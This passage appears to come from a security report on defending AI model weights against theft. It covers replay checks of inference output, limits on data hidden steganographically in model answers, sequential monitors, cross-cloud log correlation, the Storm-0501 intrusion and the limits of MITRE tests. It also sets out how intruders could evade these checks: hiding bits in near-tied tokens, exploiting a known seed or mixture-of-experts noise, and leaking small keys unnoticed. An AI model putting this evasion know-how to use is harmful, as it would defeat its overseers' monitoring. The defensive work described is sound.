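A single mismatch between two machines' answers doesn't prove interference, because machines that haven't been tampered with can also disagree. Computers round numbers, and the result depends on the order of the sums. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

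The order can depend on how many other requests a processor is handling. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number of requests in a batch, or the number or version of the processors, can significantly change a model's answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that answers vary even at temperature zero, a setting that always picks the top-scoring token. Karvonen and colleagues cite one of its experiments, in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt at that setting produced 80 different answers.

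Rounding errors are tiny, so they matter mainly when two tokens are nearly tied. In the example, "sofa" leads "mat" by 0.3, so an error of 0.01 would not change their order, but it could if the lead were only 0.005. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly on replay, and that the mismatched ones usually had only two or three candidates. The size of the gap between the tokens is therefore more informative than the mismatch alone.

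Checkers may be able to remove the noise altogether. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that common inference software already gives repeatable results, even without the settings that slow it down, if the checker has the right information about the original run. The operator would have to record that information for live traffic, but an intruder could then no longer pass off changes to the model's answers as noise.

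### Detecting a substituted model

Karvonen and colleagues used replay to check whether a server is running the model it should. Their method, Token-DiFR, measures the gap for each token, caps extreme values and averages the result over many tokens. They tested it on three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, comparing honest set-ups with deliberately altered ones.

One alteration replaced the model with a 4-bit version, which is cheaper to run. On the hardest of the three models, 300 tokens separated the 4-bit version from the legitimate ones with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With false alarms limited to 1 per cent, the score was 0.977 at 300 tokens and reached 1 at 1,000. A wrong seed took only about 100 tokens to detect. A typical chatbot service produces that much text in moments, so replacing the whole model should be easy to detect.

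Smaller changes were harder to detect when the method had to allow for several kinds of legitimate hardware. Even with 10,000 tokens from the same model, Token-DiFR couldn't detect a 10 per cent increase in temperature, which makes answers slightly more random. It could detect the increase when the checking machine matched the server's hardware and software. Such a match is harder to arrange in a hybrid cloud, where the company's own processors may differ from the rented ones. The developer would have to keep a matching reference machine for each site or accept a less sensitive check.

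A mismatch also doesn't show that anyone intended harm. The researchers tested five public services that offered the same Llama model. Groq's answers were close to the full-precision reference, and Silicon Flow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explained much of the difference. Bugs can also cause mismatches. Anthropic once had a bug that stopped the most likely tokens from being chosen and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and it went unnoticed for weeks. Replay checks might have found it sooner, so developers have a reason to run them even if nobody tries to steal anything.

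*Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* tested Token-DiFR on models that behave well at full precision but maliciously when compressed to four bits. With a full-precision reference, the method wrongly flagged benign 4-bit models as adversarial too. It detected that the served model differed from the reference but could not determine whether the difference was malicious. A developer that serves compressed models should therefore compare them with the approved compressed file, not the original.

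An alternative is to check the model's internal calculations. *TOPLOC* records a short fingerprint of them, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and reports that it detected changes of model, prompt or precision without error in its own tests. But Karvonen and colleagues say that its single threshold fails to detect slight compression, and they propose a different fingerprint that detects 4-bit compression from two tokens. No such fingerprint shows how the server chose its words, however. An intruder could write any text and run the approved model over it to produce a valid fingerprint, so this approach can't detect steganography on its own.

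All these checks need a trusted copy of the weights, so a developer can check its own service or its partner's, but customers of a closed model can't. If the approved file contains a backdoor, the trusted machine will reproduce the backdoored answer and the check will pass.

### How much an intruder can hide

A check published in November 2025, mentioned in the discussion of outbound limits, uses replay to limit how much stolen data a model's answers can carry. Its design treats the theft as a game. An intruder inside the server receives a string of random bits, which represents the model's weights, and writes an answer. A guard who knows the seed flags the answer or lets it pass. An accomplice outside then tries to recover the bits from the answer. The thieves win if the guard lets the answer pass and the accomplice recovers every bit. A guard's rule is secure if it rarely flags honest answers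 and gives the thieves almost no better chance of winning than guessing would.

The game leads to a simple limit. At each position, the guard accepts some set of tokens, and the intruder can send information only by choosing among them:

```
hidden bits in an answer ≤ sum, over all positions, of log2(number of accepted tokens)
```

If the guard accepts only one token at a position, that position can't carry hidden data. A position with two accepted tokens can carry one bit, and a position with eight can carry three. The designers estimated that about 2 per cent of positions leave a real choice, usually between two tokens, or an average of 0.02 bits per token. They called this a simplified picture and warned that an intruder might find prompts that produce more near-ties between tokens.

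In the practical version, a token is "safe" if it fits the seed well enough. A token that fits poorly is "suspicious" if it is among the model's top choices, for example its top eight, and "dangerous" otherwise. The designers tested this on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method limited hidden data to under 0.5 per cent of what the answers could otherwise carry, with a false-positive rate below 0.01 per cent.

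The charts give that rate in per cent, so a value of 10^-2 means that one honest token in 10,000 is falsely flagged, not one in 100. The rate applies to each token, so even at this level a 500-token honest answer has about a 5 per cent chance of containing at least one false flag.

If a service sends out 1,000 GB of text a day, the limit lets an intruder use only 5 GB of it, so stealing 1 TB of weights takes 200 days instead of one. The sixteen-fold compression discussed earlier would cut that to under two weeks, so a limit on outbound data is still needed even with replay checks. The 0.5 per cent figure is a ceiling that assumes an accomplice who knows the model's exact probabilities for every token. Most real thieves would manage less.

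The limit also depends on several conditions:

- The trusted machine is honest, and does not itself offer a way to steal the weights.
- A tamper-proof log records every prompt, answer and seed.
- The intruder can't predict which answers the trusted machine will replay.
- The intruder can't choose the seeds.
- There is no other way out, such as a code in the timing of the replies.

The logging condition is probably the hardest to meet on a compromised server. If that server writes the log, an intruder can make it record an untampered answer and send the customer a different one. The gateway that passes answers to customers should therefore keep the log, on a machine the intruder doesn't control.

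An intruder who controls the seeds can also defeat the check by trying many until one produces the desired words, because the replay will then match perfectly. The designers therefore advise against letting customers set seeds. Karvonen and colleagues, however, want providers of open-weight models to let customers set them, so that customers can replay answers for themselves. A service probably can't offer both protections on the same traffic.

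Replaying every answer would take a lot of computing, but a sample can be enough. If 1 per cent of answers carry hidden data, about 460 randomly chosen answers give a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. The trusted machine still has to flag that answer as suspicious, and if the intruder is careful, one answer rarely contains enough evidence.

### Adding up evidence over many answers

The 2025 check came without a rule for combining its results over time. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) first tests the obvious rule, which is to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token. This rule raised an alarm on 98 to 100 per cent of honest streams of 250 answers. It raised none against an intruder who didn't know the seed, because the altered tokens were all among the model's likely choices and so counted only as suspicious.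 The 0.5 per cent limit therefore holds only if someone also notices when suspicious tokens become more common than usual.

Counting mismatches isn't enough either, because between 41 and 87 per cent of answers in honest traffic contained at least one, depending on the model. The researchers therefore look at where the mismatches occur. A mismatch where the top tokens were nearly tied is probably due to rounding, but one where the top token had a clear lead is harder to explain.

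Their monitor checks seven conditions after each answer. The loosest is that the answer contains any mismatch at all, and the other six require a mismatch at a position with an increasingly clear lead. Each condition has an evidence score that starts at 1. Suppose at most 20 per cent of honest answers meet a condition. At the monitor's strongest setting, the score triples when an answer meets it and halves when an answer doesn't. For honest answers, the average multiplier is then

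```
0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1
```

so the score has no average tendency to grow. If an intruder's changes cause 60 per cent of answers to meet the condition, the score typically grows by nearly half with each answer. The monitor raises an alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200.

On honest traffic, a score of this kind has at most a one-in-200 (0.5 per cent) chance of reaching 200, however long the monitor runs. The researchers allow another 0.5 per cent for the possibility that they underestimated how often honest answers meet the conditions, so the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life is at most 1 per cent. A daily test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would raise three or four false alarms a year. The limit applies to each monitor separately, so a developer with one on each of 1,000 servers could still expect up to ten false alarms over their lifetimes.

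The results depend heavily on whether the intruder knows the seed. Without it, the intruder can't tell which positions are near-ties once the noise is added, so many changes land where honest mismatches are rare. The monitor caught this attack in every test stream on all four models, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. An intruder who knows the seed can restrict the changes to near-ties. The table shows how often the monitor caught this second attack within 250 answers, at three rates of hiding data.

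| Model | Hidden bits per token | Streams that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 / 0.018 / 0.036 | 0% / 46% / 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 / 0.026 / 0.047 | 6% / 100% / 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010 / 0.024 / 0.046 | 0% / 0% / 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007 / 0.017 / 0.030 | 0% / 0% / 0% |

The last two models send each token through only some of their parts, a design called mixture of experts. They also had three to four times as many mismatches per token that weren't caused by tampering, which made the intruder harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause. Still, many leading models use it, so the results in the bottom half of the table are more worrying.

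The case where the intruder lacks the seed is also the less realistic one for an ordinary server, because the server needs the seed to choose its tokens and an intruder with full control can normally read it. To keep the seed secret, the developer would have to move the choice of tokens to a separate, protected component. The researchers don't assume that the seed stays secret after a complete takeover, and a developer that hasn't made this change shouldn't assume it either.

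The samples were small. For each model, the researchers used 125 honest answers to set the thresholds for the conditions, another 125 to measure how often honest answers met those conditions, and 250 for testing. They made 1,000 test streams by drawing repeatedly from those 250 answers, so the streams are not independent trials. No honest stream raised an alarm, which is encouraging, but the case for the 1 per cent bound rests on the mathematics rather than on this test.

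The mathematics assumes that live traffic resembles the calibration traffic, with the same model, hardware, software and mix of prompts. A software update, a new group of customers or an accomplice sending prompts that produce many near-ties could break this assumption. The developer would have to recalibrate after each significant change, during a period when it knows the server is clean. If the intruder is already hiding data during recalibration, the monitor will treat the altered answers as normal.

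### Why small secrets remain exposed

A replay check, like a limit on outbound data, protects model weights far better than it protects small secrets. At 0.02 bits of hidden data per token, sending out 1 TB of weights takes about 4 × 10^14 tokens. A service that sends 1 TB of text a day, at two bytes per token, would take more than two years to produce that many, even if every answer carried hidden data.

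At the same rate, a 256-bit encryption key takes only 12,800 tokens, or 25 answers of 512 tokens each. In the tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the 250 answers in the fastest attack with the seed contained about 70,000 tokens. At 0.03 bits per token, those answers could carry about 2,100 bits, enough for eight such keys. None of the test streams raised an alarm.

Sampling makes small leaks even easier to miss. If the trusted machine replays one answer in 10,000, the chance that it picks any of the 25 answers containing the key is about 0.25 per cent. That rate may be adequate against a thief who needs months of altered answers, but it offers almost no protection against one who needs only half a minute of them.

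A key can be worth as much as the model to a thief who has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights from a poorly guarded store. Stricter replay checks can't solve this, because they have to tolerate the normal variation in honest answers, which is enough to hide 25 altered ones. The practical remedy is to keep such keys off inference servers wherever possible, and to ensure that any key a server must hold opens nothing else.

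## Joining signals from company data centres and several clouds

If an intruder takes a decryption key from an inference server and copies an encrypted backup of the weights from another site, the two thefts appear in different logs, which different teams often read. Vectra AI's *Hybrid cloud threat detection*, a page from a network monitoring vendor, describes one team with the data centre's logs, another with the cloud's, and others who watch sign-ins and traffic. None of them can see the whole attack. XDR should combine their records, but only if it can work out which ones concern the same person or machine.

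### From separate records to one incident

After collecting the records, the platform translates them into a common format, because each cloud has its own names for the same facts. The last column below shows the names in the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), an open standard that AWS, Splunk and other companies launched in 2022.

| Fact | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure | OCSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
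| Time | `eventTime` | `timestamp` | `time` | `time` |
| Caller | `userIdentity` | `principalEmail` | `identity` | `actor.user` |
| Caller's address | `sourceIPAddress` | `callerIp` | `callerIpAddress` | `src_endpoint.ip` |
| Action | `eventName` | `methodName` | `operationName` | `api.operation` |

One rule can then search all three clouds. But OCSF standardises field names, not their values. For the same engineer, the caller field may contain a role name in the AWS record and an email address in the Google Cloud record.

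The platform therefore has to decide which names belong together. A query by Raae_ and Chavarria shows how rough this matching can be. It joins network and file records from the same device and user to find employees who may be sending sensitive files to outside chatbots. To make device names match, it cuts each name at the first dot and converts it to capitals. This correctly matches "gpu01" to "GPU01.dev.example", but it also treats "gpu01.berlin.example" and "gpu01.oregon.example" as one machine. If the same service account runs on both, the query will mix up their records.

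The query keeps a pair of records if they are no more than 240 minutes apart, but it compares only the latest network record with the latest file record for each device and user. If someone copies a confidential file at 9:00, uploads it to a chatbot at 9:05, and opens the chatbot again at 17:00, the query measures a gap of eight hours and misses the upload. Comparing every file record with the network records that follow it would avoid this but would require more computing.

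The platform links records that share an identity, machine, file or address within a set time, and treats each connected group as one incident. Each suspicious record adds to the incident's score, and the platform raises an alert when the score is high enough.

### A theft across two clouds

The imaginary developer trains models in its own data centre, stores checkpoints in AWS and evaluates models in Google Cloud. It has turned on logging for reads and writes of stored files in both clouds. An intruder steals the session of an engineer called Ines Roth. The platform raises an alert at 70 points, and the points are invented for this example.

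| Time and step | Record | Tool that holds it | Why it looks harmless alone | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21:04, laptop session stolen | An unfamiliar program reads the browser's cookie file on `IROTH-LT` | EDR | Backup tools read the file too | 20 |
| 21:31, login to the data centre | `ines.roth@dev.example` connects from a new address with a valid session | Sign-in log | She often works from hotels | 15 |
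| 21:58, cloud role borrowed | `iroth` takes on the role `checkpoint-sync` | AWS audit log | Engineers use the role to restart failed copies | 15 |
| 22:10 to 22:37, checkpoint copied to the second cloud | `eval-copy` writes 400 files, with no approved request | Google Cloud audit log | The evaluation team receives checkpoints most weeks | 25 |
| 23:20 to 23:47, outbound transfer | A virtual machine sends 2 TB to a new address | Google Cloud flow records | The team also publishes large datasets | 25 |

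The first four records together reach 75 points, though none comes close to 70 on its own, so the alert should come within minutes of the first copied file. That leaves the team about an hour before the outbound transfer starts.

The alert depends on several links that someone had to prepare. The device inventory shows that the laptop belongs to Roth, and the staff directory shows that her email address and `iroth` are the same person. The last two records share an identity if the virtual machine runs as `eval-copy`.

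The identity records don't connect the `checkpoint-sync` role in AWS to the `eval-copy` service account in Google Cloud, so the defender can link them only through the files. AWS's log shows the role reading 400 files, and Google Cloud's shows the service account writing 400 files with the same names in the same minutes. If the intruder renames the files or packs them into one archive, the defender has only the matching times to go on.

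Without that link, the platform has two incidents of 50 points each and raises no alert, even though it has collected every record. Lowering the threshold to 50 would catch both incidents, but it would also raise an alert whenever an engineer restarts a copy from a hotel soon after a backup tool reads her browser's cookie file.

### What breaks the links

Address translation hides which machine in the data centre made a request. Thousands of machines may share one public address, and AWS records that address when `iroth` takes on the role. The company's gateway logs which machine used which port at which time, but AWS's audit log gives the address without the port. If 40 machines contacted AWS in the same second, the two logs together still leave 40 candidates.

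Clock errors can reverse the order of events. If the gateway that records a login has a clock four minutes fast, a command that ran two minutes after the login will seem to have run two minutes before it. A rule that requires the login to come first will then ignore the pair. Synchronising the clocks mostly fixes this, but it doesn't help with records that arrive late. The platform can wait for the slowest log before it searches, but some Azure records take 20 minutes, by which time the intruder has copied most of the checkpoint. It is better to search at once and repeat the search as late records arrive, although analysts then have to cope with incidents that change while they read them.

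Containers cause a similar problem with addresses. A container is an isolated program that a cluster can create and delete within seconds, and the next container may get the same address. AWS's flow records cover periods of up to ten minutes by default, and several containers may have used the same address in that time. The defender therefore needs the cluster's record of which container had the address at each moment. Kubernetes, the software that runs many of these clusters, deletes its event records after an hour by default, so the defender has to copy them elsewhere.

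Operators may leave security agents off machines with GPUs, the processors that train and run models, because an agent uses processor time and a faulty update could halt a training run across thousands of machines. Without an agent, they lose the record of which programs opened the model's weights. Even an agent would miss some transfers, because many clusters let the network card read a GPU's memory without involving the operating system. Job schedulers, storage logs and network switches can supply some of the missing information, but they usually identify the job or machine rather than the program that copied the data.

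### Records that only a provider or partner has

A cloud customer can usually get the audit log for its own account, flow and DNS records for its own virtual network, and anything its rented machines log. Only the provider has logs of the physical machines, the software that divides them between customers, and who entered the building. Google Cloud and some other providers offer customers a log of staff access to their data, but customers have to trust the provider to write it honestly.

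The provider also knows what happens in its other customers' accounts. If the intruder had sent the checkpoint to a bucket in someone else's Google Cloud account, Google could have looked up who pays for that account. The developer would have to ask, and Google might require a court order before answering.

A partner that hosts the model has the same advantage over the developer. A contract can fix this by giving the developer a live feed of reads of the partner's copy, a stable identifier for each of the partner's employees and programs, and someone to phone at night. The feed needs to be live because a monthly report would only help explain a theft afterwards.

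### Storm-0501, an attack from the company network into the cloud

Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes an attack that spread from a company's own network into its cloud. Storm-0501 is Microsoft's name for a criminal group that steals data and demands a ransom. The victim was a large company whose subsidiaries each had their own login directory and often their own Azure environment, called a tenant.

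The group already had full control of one directory when Microsoft's report begins. On the machines it reached, it checked whether Microsoft's endpoint agent was running, probably so that it could work from machines without it. Only one of the compromised directories had the agent on a significant number of machines. The group also took over a server that lacked the agent and copied accounts from the local directory to the cloud. Using that server's account, it mapped the first tenant and tried to sign in as several privileged users, but the cloud's access rules and multi-factor authentication blocked the attempts.

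The group then moved to another directory and compromised a second synchronisation server, connected to a different tenant. There it found a non-human account with Global Administrator rights, the highest role in the tenant, and no second login factor. It reset the account's password in the local directory, and the synchronisation service copied the new password to the cloud, as designed. When the group signed in, Microsoft's system prompted it to register a second factor, so it registered its own. The company's rules also required a device known to both the local directory and the cloud, so the group tried one machine after another until it found a server that qualified.

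Most of these steps would look routine in the log that recorded them. A service synchronised a password, an account registered a second factor, and an administrator logged in from a company server. Vectra AI recommends a high-severity alert for that login, because administrators don't normally work from servers. The rule has to distinguish servers from laptops, because company policy required every administrator to use a certain kind of device.

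The group used the administrator's account to give itself ownership of the company's Azure resources. It opened storage accounts to the internet, fetched their access keys and copied the data out with AzCopy, Microsoft's copying tool. It then deleted storage and backups, and demanded the ransom over Teams. Microsoft doesn't name the victim or say how much data the group took. It mentions no model weights, but the group could have copied checkpoints kept in Azure Storage the same way. Using access keys would also have made the copying harder to trace, because Azure can record who fetched a key but not who used it to download data.

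Microsoft's XDR product has an alert for almost this situation. It fires when someone raises their own Azure access while logged in to a device involved in suspected credential theft. Microsoft lists the alert as available but doesn't say that it fired in this attack. The alert needs endpoint records from the device, and the first synchronisation server had no agent to supply them.

Microsoft's first recommendations are settings for its endpoint agent, such as one that stops intruders from switching it off. These don't help on machines without the agent, and Microsoft's advice on cloud accounts would probably have helped more in this attack. If administrators' cloud accounts aren't connected to the local directory, nobody can take them over by resetting a local password. If every privileged account already has a second factor, an intruder can't be the first to register one. Microsoft also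 recommends limiting synchronisation accounts to known addresses, and has since reduced those accounts' permissions. Locking storage against changes, which it also recommends, protects backups from deletion but not from copying, and the group removed several of the locks.

### What independent tests measure

The best-known independent tests of these products come from MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centres for the government. It maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and since 2018 has run ATT&CK Evaluations, in which its staff imitate a known group step by step in a test network. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains how MITRE grades each step. The lowest grade above no detection, "telemetry", means the product recorded the event but didn't flag it as malicious. The second-highest grade means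 the alert identified what the attacker was trying to achieve, and the highest means it also identified how.

MITRE (2025) included attacks within a cloud for the first time in its latest published evaluation round. One scenario imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that steals identities and misuses cloud services, and the other Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group. MITRE doesn't rank the products, so vendors choose how to count detections. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) notes that several of the eleven participants advertised 100 per cent detection.

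The results depend heavily on what counts as a detection. Techzine (2025) put the average detection rate at almost 100 per cent. *EDR und XDR*, in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, counted only alerts at the two highest levels that appeared without a change to the product's settings. By that count, the median product caught 33 of 90 steps, although three products caught 89 or 90 with no false alarms. Techzine's average and this median could both be right if Techzine included lower-level alerts.

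The cloud scenario was harder, with a median of 21 of 62 steps caught, compared with 19 of 28 in the espionage scenario. One product caught 23 of the 28 espionage steps at the two highest levels and none of the cloud steps. A developer with checkpoints in two clouds should therefore ask for the cloud result and ignore the combined score.

Shen and colleagues give an older example of how much a claim can differ from the data. CrowdStrike claimed to have detected all 20 steps of one round, but those steps contained 174 smaller ones. The product missed 22 of these and raised no alarm for another 88, so it raised an alarm for 64, or 37 per cent.

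Their more important criticism is that MITRE grades each step separately, although a defender needs to see how the steps connect. In one attack they reconstructed, a product that missed a program loading a malicious file would be unable to link the later steps to the earlier ones, while missing another step would make no difference. In the theft from the imaginary developer, a product could score well on all five records and still fail to connect the activity in the two clouds. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* gives some indication of which vendors group alerts well. In 2025, CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced a handful of alerts per scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds.

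Forrester also reports that devices without agents were a blind spot for many vendors, as they were for Storm-0501's victim. MITRE had planned a further test in which an attacker manipulates the trust between identity systems, but dropped it because the malicious changes were too hard to distinguish from legitimate administration. Storm-0501 did something very similar when it registered its own domain as trusted by the victim's tenant, which let it sign in as almost any user.

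The tests contain far less ordinary activity than a working company does. MITRE began to measure false alarms only in 2024, when it added harmless background activity. CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors of ransomware* quotes MITRE's manager as saying that some products had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. IT-Administrator counted 40 false alarms across the eleven products in 2025, but MITRE had planted the harmless events, so the count is a poor guide to the false-positive rate in daily use. The test network is also small and lacks the old systems and forgotten exceptions of a real one. Vendors know months ahead which group MITRE will imitate, and according to Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, the 2024 round included a day for changing settings and trying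 again.

Results from live networks look worse, although they measure something different. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) reports figures from Picus Labs, whose parent company sells such simulations. Once the simulated attacker was inside, defences blocked 37 per cent of its actions. They blocked 85 to 90 per cent of lateral movement and attempts to gain higher permissions, but only about 10 per cent of attempts to map the network. These percentages mostly count blocked actions, so a product that recorded the mapping without blocking it and used the record later would not raise them.

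The number of participants in MITRE's tests has also fallen, from 30 in 2023 to 11 in 2025, and Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks have all withdrawn, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026). Several vendors have joined a new test by the British company SE Labs, with results due in January 2027. The SE Labs test follows whole attacks and separates products that stopped the attacker from those that detected the attack but let it continue, which is closer to what a model's owner needs to know. AV-Comparatives (2026), an Austrian testing company, certified nine products in May after a 14-stage attack with some harmless administrative work mixed in. It names only the products that passed, so a buyer can't tell how many failed.

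### Which attacks on AI leave records

MITRE's announcement of the 2025 round doesn't mention an AI model, a checkpoint store or an inference server among the targets. MITRE has a separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems, called ATLAS, based on real incidents and researchers' demonstrations. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) pairs ATLAS threats with standard security controls for a system's environment, software platform, model and data. A defender can pair ATLAS techniques with log records in the same way.

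| ATLAS technique | Matching record | When the record is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Valid Accounts | Sign-ins and role changes | The intruder uses a session that is already open |
| Discover AI Artifacts | Requests to list models and files | Listing isn't logged by default on some services |
| AI Artifact Collection | Reads of checkpoint files | Read logging is off |
| Exfiltration via Cyber Means | Flow records and proxy logs | The data leaves through a partner's network |
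| Exfiltration via AI Inference API | Prompts, answers and billing | The customer's contract forbids storing prompts |
| Manipulate AI Model | A write to storage, or a changed hash | The change happened during training |
| Create Proxy AI Model | None at the developer | The attacker trains the imitation elsewhere |

Most techniques that lead to weight theft leave traces in records that XDR products already handle, if logging is turned on. Detecting model extraction through the query interface requires prompt and billing records, which a security team may not receive.

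A developer can test these links without waiting for MITRE. It can fill a dummy checkpoint with random numbers, have a colleague copy it along the route in the worked example, and see whether the platform produces one incident, two or none. The analysts on duty shouldn't know the test date in advance. Picus's results suggest running the test in the live network, where the missing agents and shared addresses are.

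## False alarms, and the time left to respond

A test with a dummy checkpoint shows whether a platform detects a theft, but not how many harmless events would set off the same alarm. On a large network, analysts may get so many false alarms that they don't reach the real one until after the weights have left the network.

### Why most alarms are false

Real attacks are very rare among the events a detector examines, and this base rate affects the value of an alarm more than most people expect. Suppose the imaginary developer has one million sessions a day and one attempted theft in 100 days. Its detector catches 99 per cent of attempts and has a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, so it raises an alarm on one harmless session in 1,000. Analysts then get 1,000 false alarms a day, or 100,000 over the 100 days, so only about one alarm in 100,000 is real.

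With a false-positive rate of one in a million, there is one false alarm a day, which a small team can investigate properly. But that still makes 100 false alarms for each real one, so only about 1 per cent of alarms are real. The general formula is

```
share of alarms that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 - b) × f)
```

where b is the base rate (here one in 100 million), d is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f is the false-positive rate. Because b is so small, f matters far more than d. Catching every attempt instead of 99 per cent of them would add one real alarm every 27 years, while halving f would halve the analysts' work. Overall accuracy is a useless measure here, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.999999 per cent of sessions.

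Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small network with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught all 20 of those records, it would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be real, and he expected staff to have stopped paying attention to them. He also mentioned security lore that the best time to get past a burglar alarm is during the day, when the guards are used to false alarms.

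Axelsson acknowledged that his figures were guesses, but attacks were 2,000 times as common among his records as they are among the developer's sessions. Estimates from working security teams vary a lot. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on automated alarm handling, cites one study in which close to 99 per cent of alarms were false, and industry reports that put the figure at 40 to 45 per cent. These are shares of alarms, not false-positive rates, and they cover every kind of attack, most of which are much more common than model theft.

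### Two signals and their shared causes

Raising an alarm only when two signals fire together can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose an unusual login and an unusual read of the weights each occur in 0.1 per cent of harmless sessions. If they are independent, both occur in one harmless session in a million. With a million such sessions a day, the developer gets one joint alarm a day instead of 2,000 separate ones. The developer also misses slightly more thefts, because two signals that each catch 99 per cent of attempts will both fire on only about 98 per cent.

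This calculation fails when one harmless event sets off both signals. A software release can move jobs to new machines, give them new roles and make them reload every weight file within the same hour. If such shared causes account for a tenth of the login alarms, about 100 harmless sessions a day will trigger both signals. The joint rate is then one in 10,000, a hundred times the rate that multiplication gives. A third signal won't help much if the release sets it off too. A replay check, for example, may react to a bug in the new software.

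A developer should count how often the signals have fired together, including on release days, instead of multiplying their separate rates. It could also mute the alarms during releases, but an intruder who knows the schedule would then time the theft for a release.

Joined signals still did much better than single ones in the simulation reported in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026). The simulated company, modelled on Google's published designs, produced 415,000 log events a day and faced 26 kinds of attack, including theft of model weights. Canale measured how many attacks each method found within a limit of ten false alarms a day, because analysts' attention runs out before computing power does. Simple pattern rules found 73 per cent of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day, and within the limit they found almost none. The best method, which passes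 suspicion along the links between people, machines and programs, found 71 per cent within the limit. For attacks that crossed several systems, following these links raised the share found from 62 to 81 per cent with the same signals.

Attacks are unusually easy to find in the simulated company because every system keeps logs and the tables that connect identities are complete. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's methods found the test attackers within the limit only once. When the simulated company grew tenfold and the limit stayed at ten, the share of attacks found fell by half.

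### How long a theft can stay hidden

A weak detector gets many chances to catch a slow thief. If the chance of discovery is p each day, a theft that lasts T days finishes unseen with probability

```
(1 - p)^T
```

At p = 1 per cent, that is 99 per cent for a theft that takes one day, 88 per cent for 12.5 days and 13 per cent for 200 days. A thief hiding a terabyte of weights in a service's answers would need roughly one day without replay checks and 200 days with them, which sixteen-fold compression would cut to 12.5 days.

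Brown and colleagues use this formula with a much lower p of 0.1 per cent, because they expect attackers to adjust their activity to avoid notice. A 200-day theft then succeeds 82 per cent of the time. Nobody has measured p for the theft of weights, so the result depends heavily on a guess.

The formula also assumes that p stays the same however fast the thief works, which Brown and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose that copying at a tenth of the speed makes discovery ten times less likely each day. Then 20 days at a daily risk of 1 per cent and 200 days at 0.1 per cent both give the thief about an 82 per cent chance of escaping discovery. Slowing the thief down helps only if part of the risk doesn't depend on speed, such as the chance that an engineer stumbles on the thief's program.

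A missing log causes a worse problem, because it is missing every day. Suppose there is an even chance that the developer's monitoring can't detect a particular theft at all, and otherwise a 2 per cent chance of discovery each day. The average is still 1 per cent a day, but the thief's chance of finishing in 200 days is 51 per cent, compared with 13 per cent if the daily chance of discovery were always 1 per cent.

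### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* distinguishes three speeds of theft, and each needs a different response.

A fast theft finishes before anyone can intervene. In the paper's example, an intruder controls 10,000 servers and has each one send a ten-thousandth of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, each server sends 100 MB, which takes less than a second at 1 Gbit/s. Only a limit already in place or an automatic block can stop a theft this fast.

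An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, which is long enough for a response team to investigate and intervene. The team needs someone on duty at night with the authority to cut off a production system without waiting for a manager's approval.

To catch a slow theft, which takes months or years, the developer needs logs that go back that far and a test that accumulates weak evidence over many answers. The paper suggests that the model may no longer be valuable by the time the thief has all of it. That is plausible for a commercial rival, who could buy access to something better by then. It is less reassuring if the developer is worried about misuse, because a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so a year later.

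### How long intruders stay in practice

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median was 14 days in the targeted attacks that Google's incident-response company investigated during 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who get inside by being hired. High-tech companies were the most common targets, at 17 per cent of cases (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*).

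*Nowhere, man* (2026), from the British security company Sophos, gives a median of only three days before intruders were detected. It covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, 84 per cent of them from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. The median was two days for customers Sophos was already monitoring. Much of Sophos' work involves ransomware gangs, who eventually reveal themselves, so these figures are a poor guide to how long a spy would go undetected.

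If the chance of discovery were the same every day, each median would imply one value of p. The table uses these values to estimate how often thefts of different lengths would finish undiscovered.

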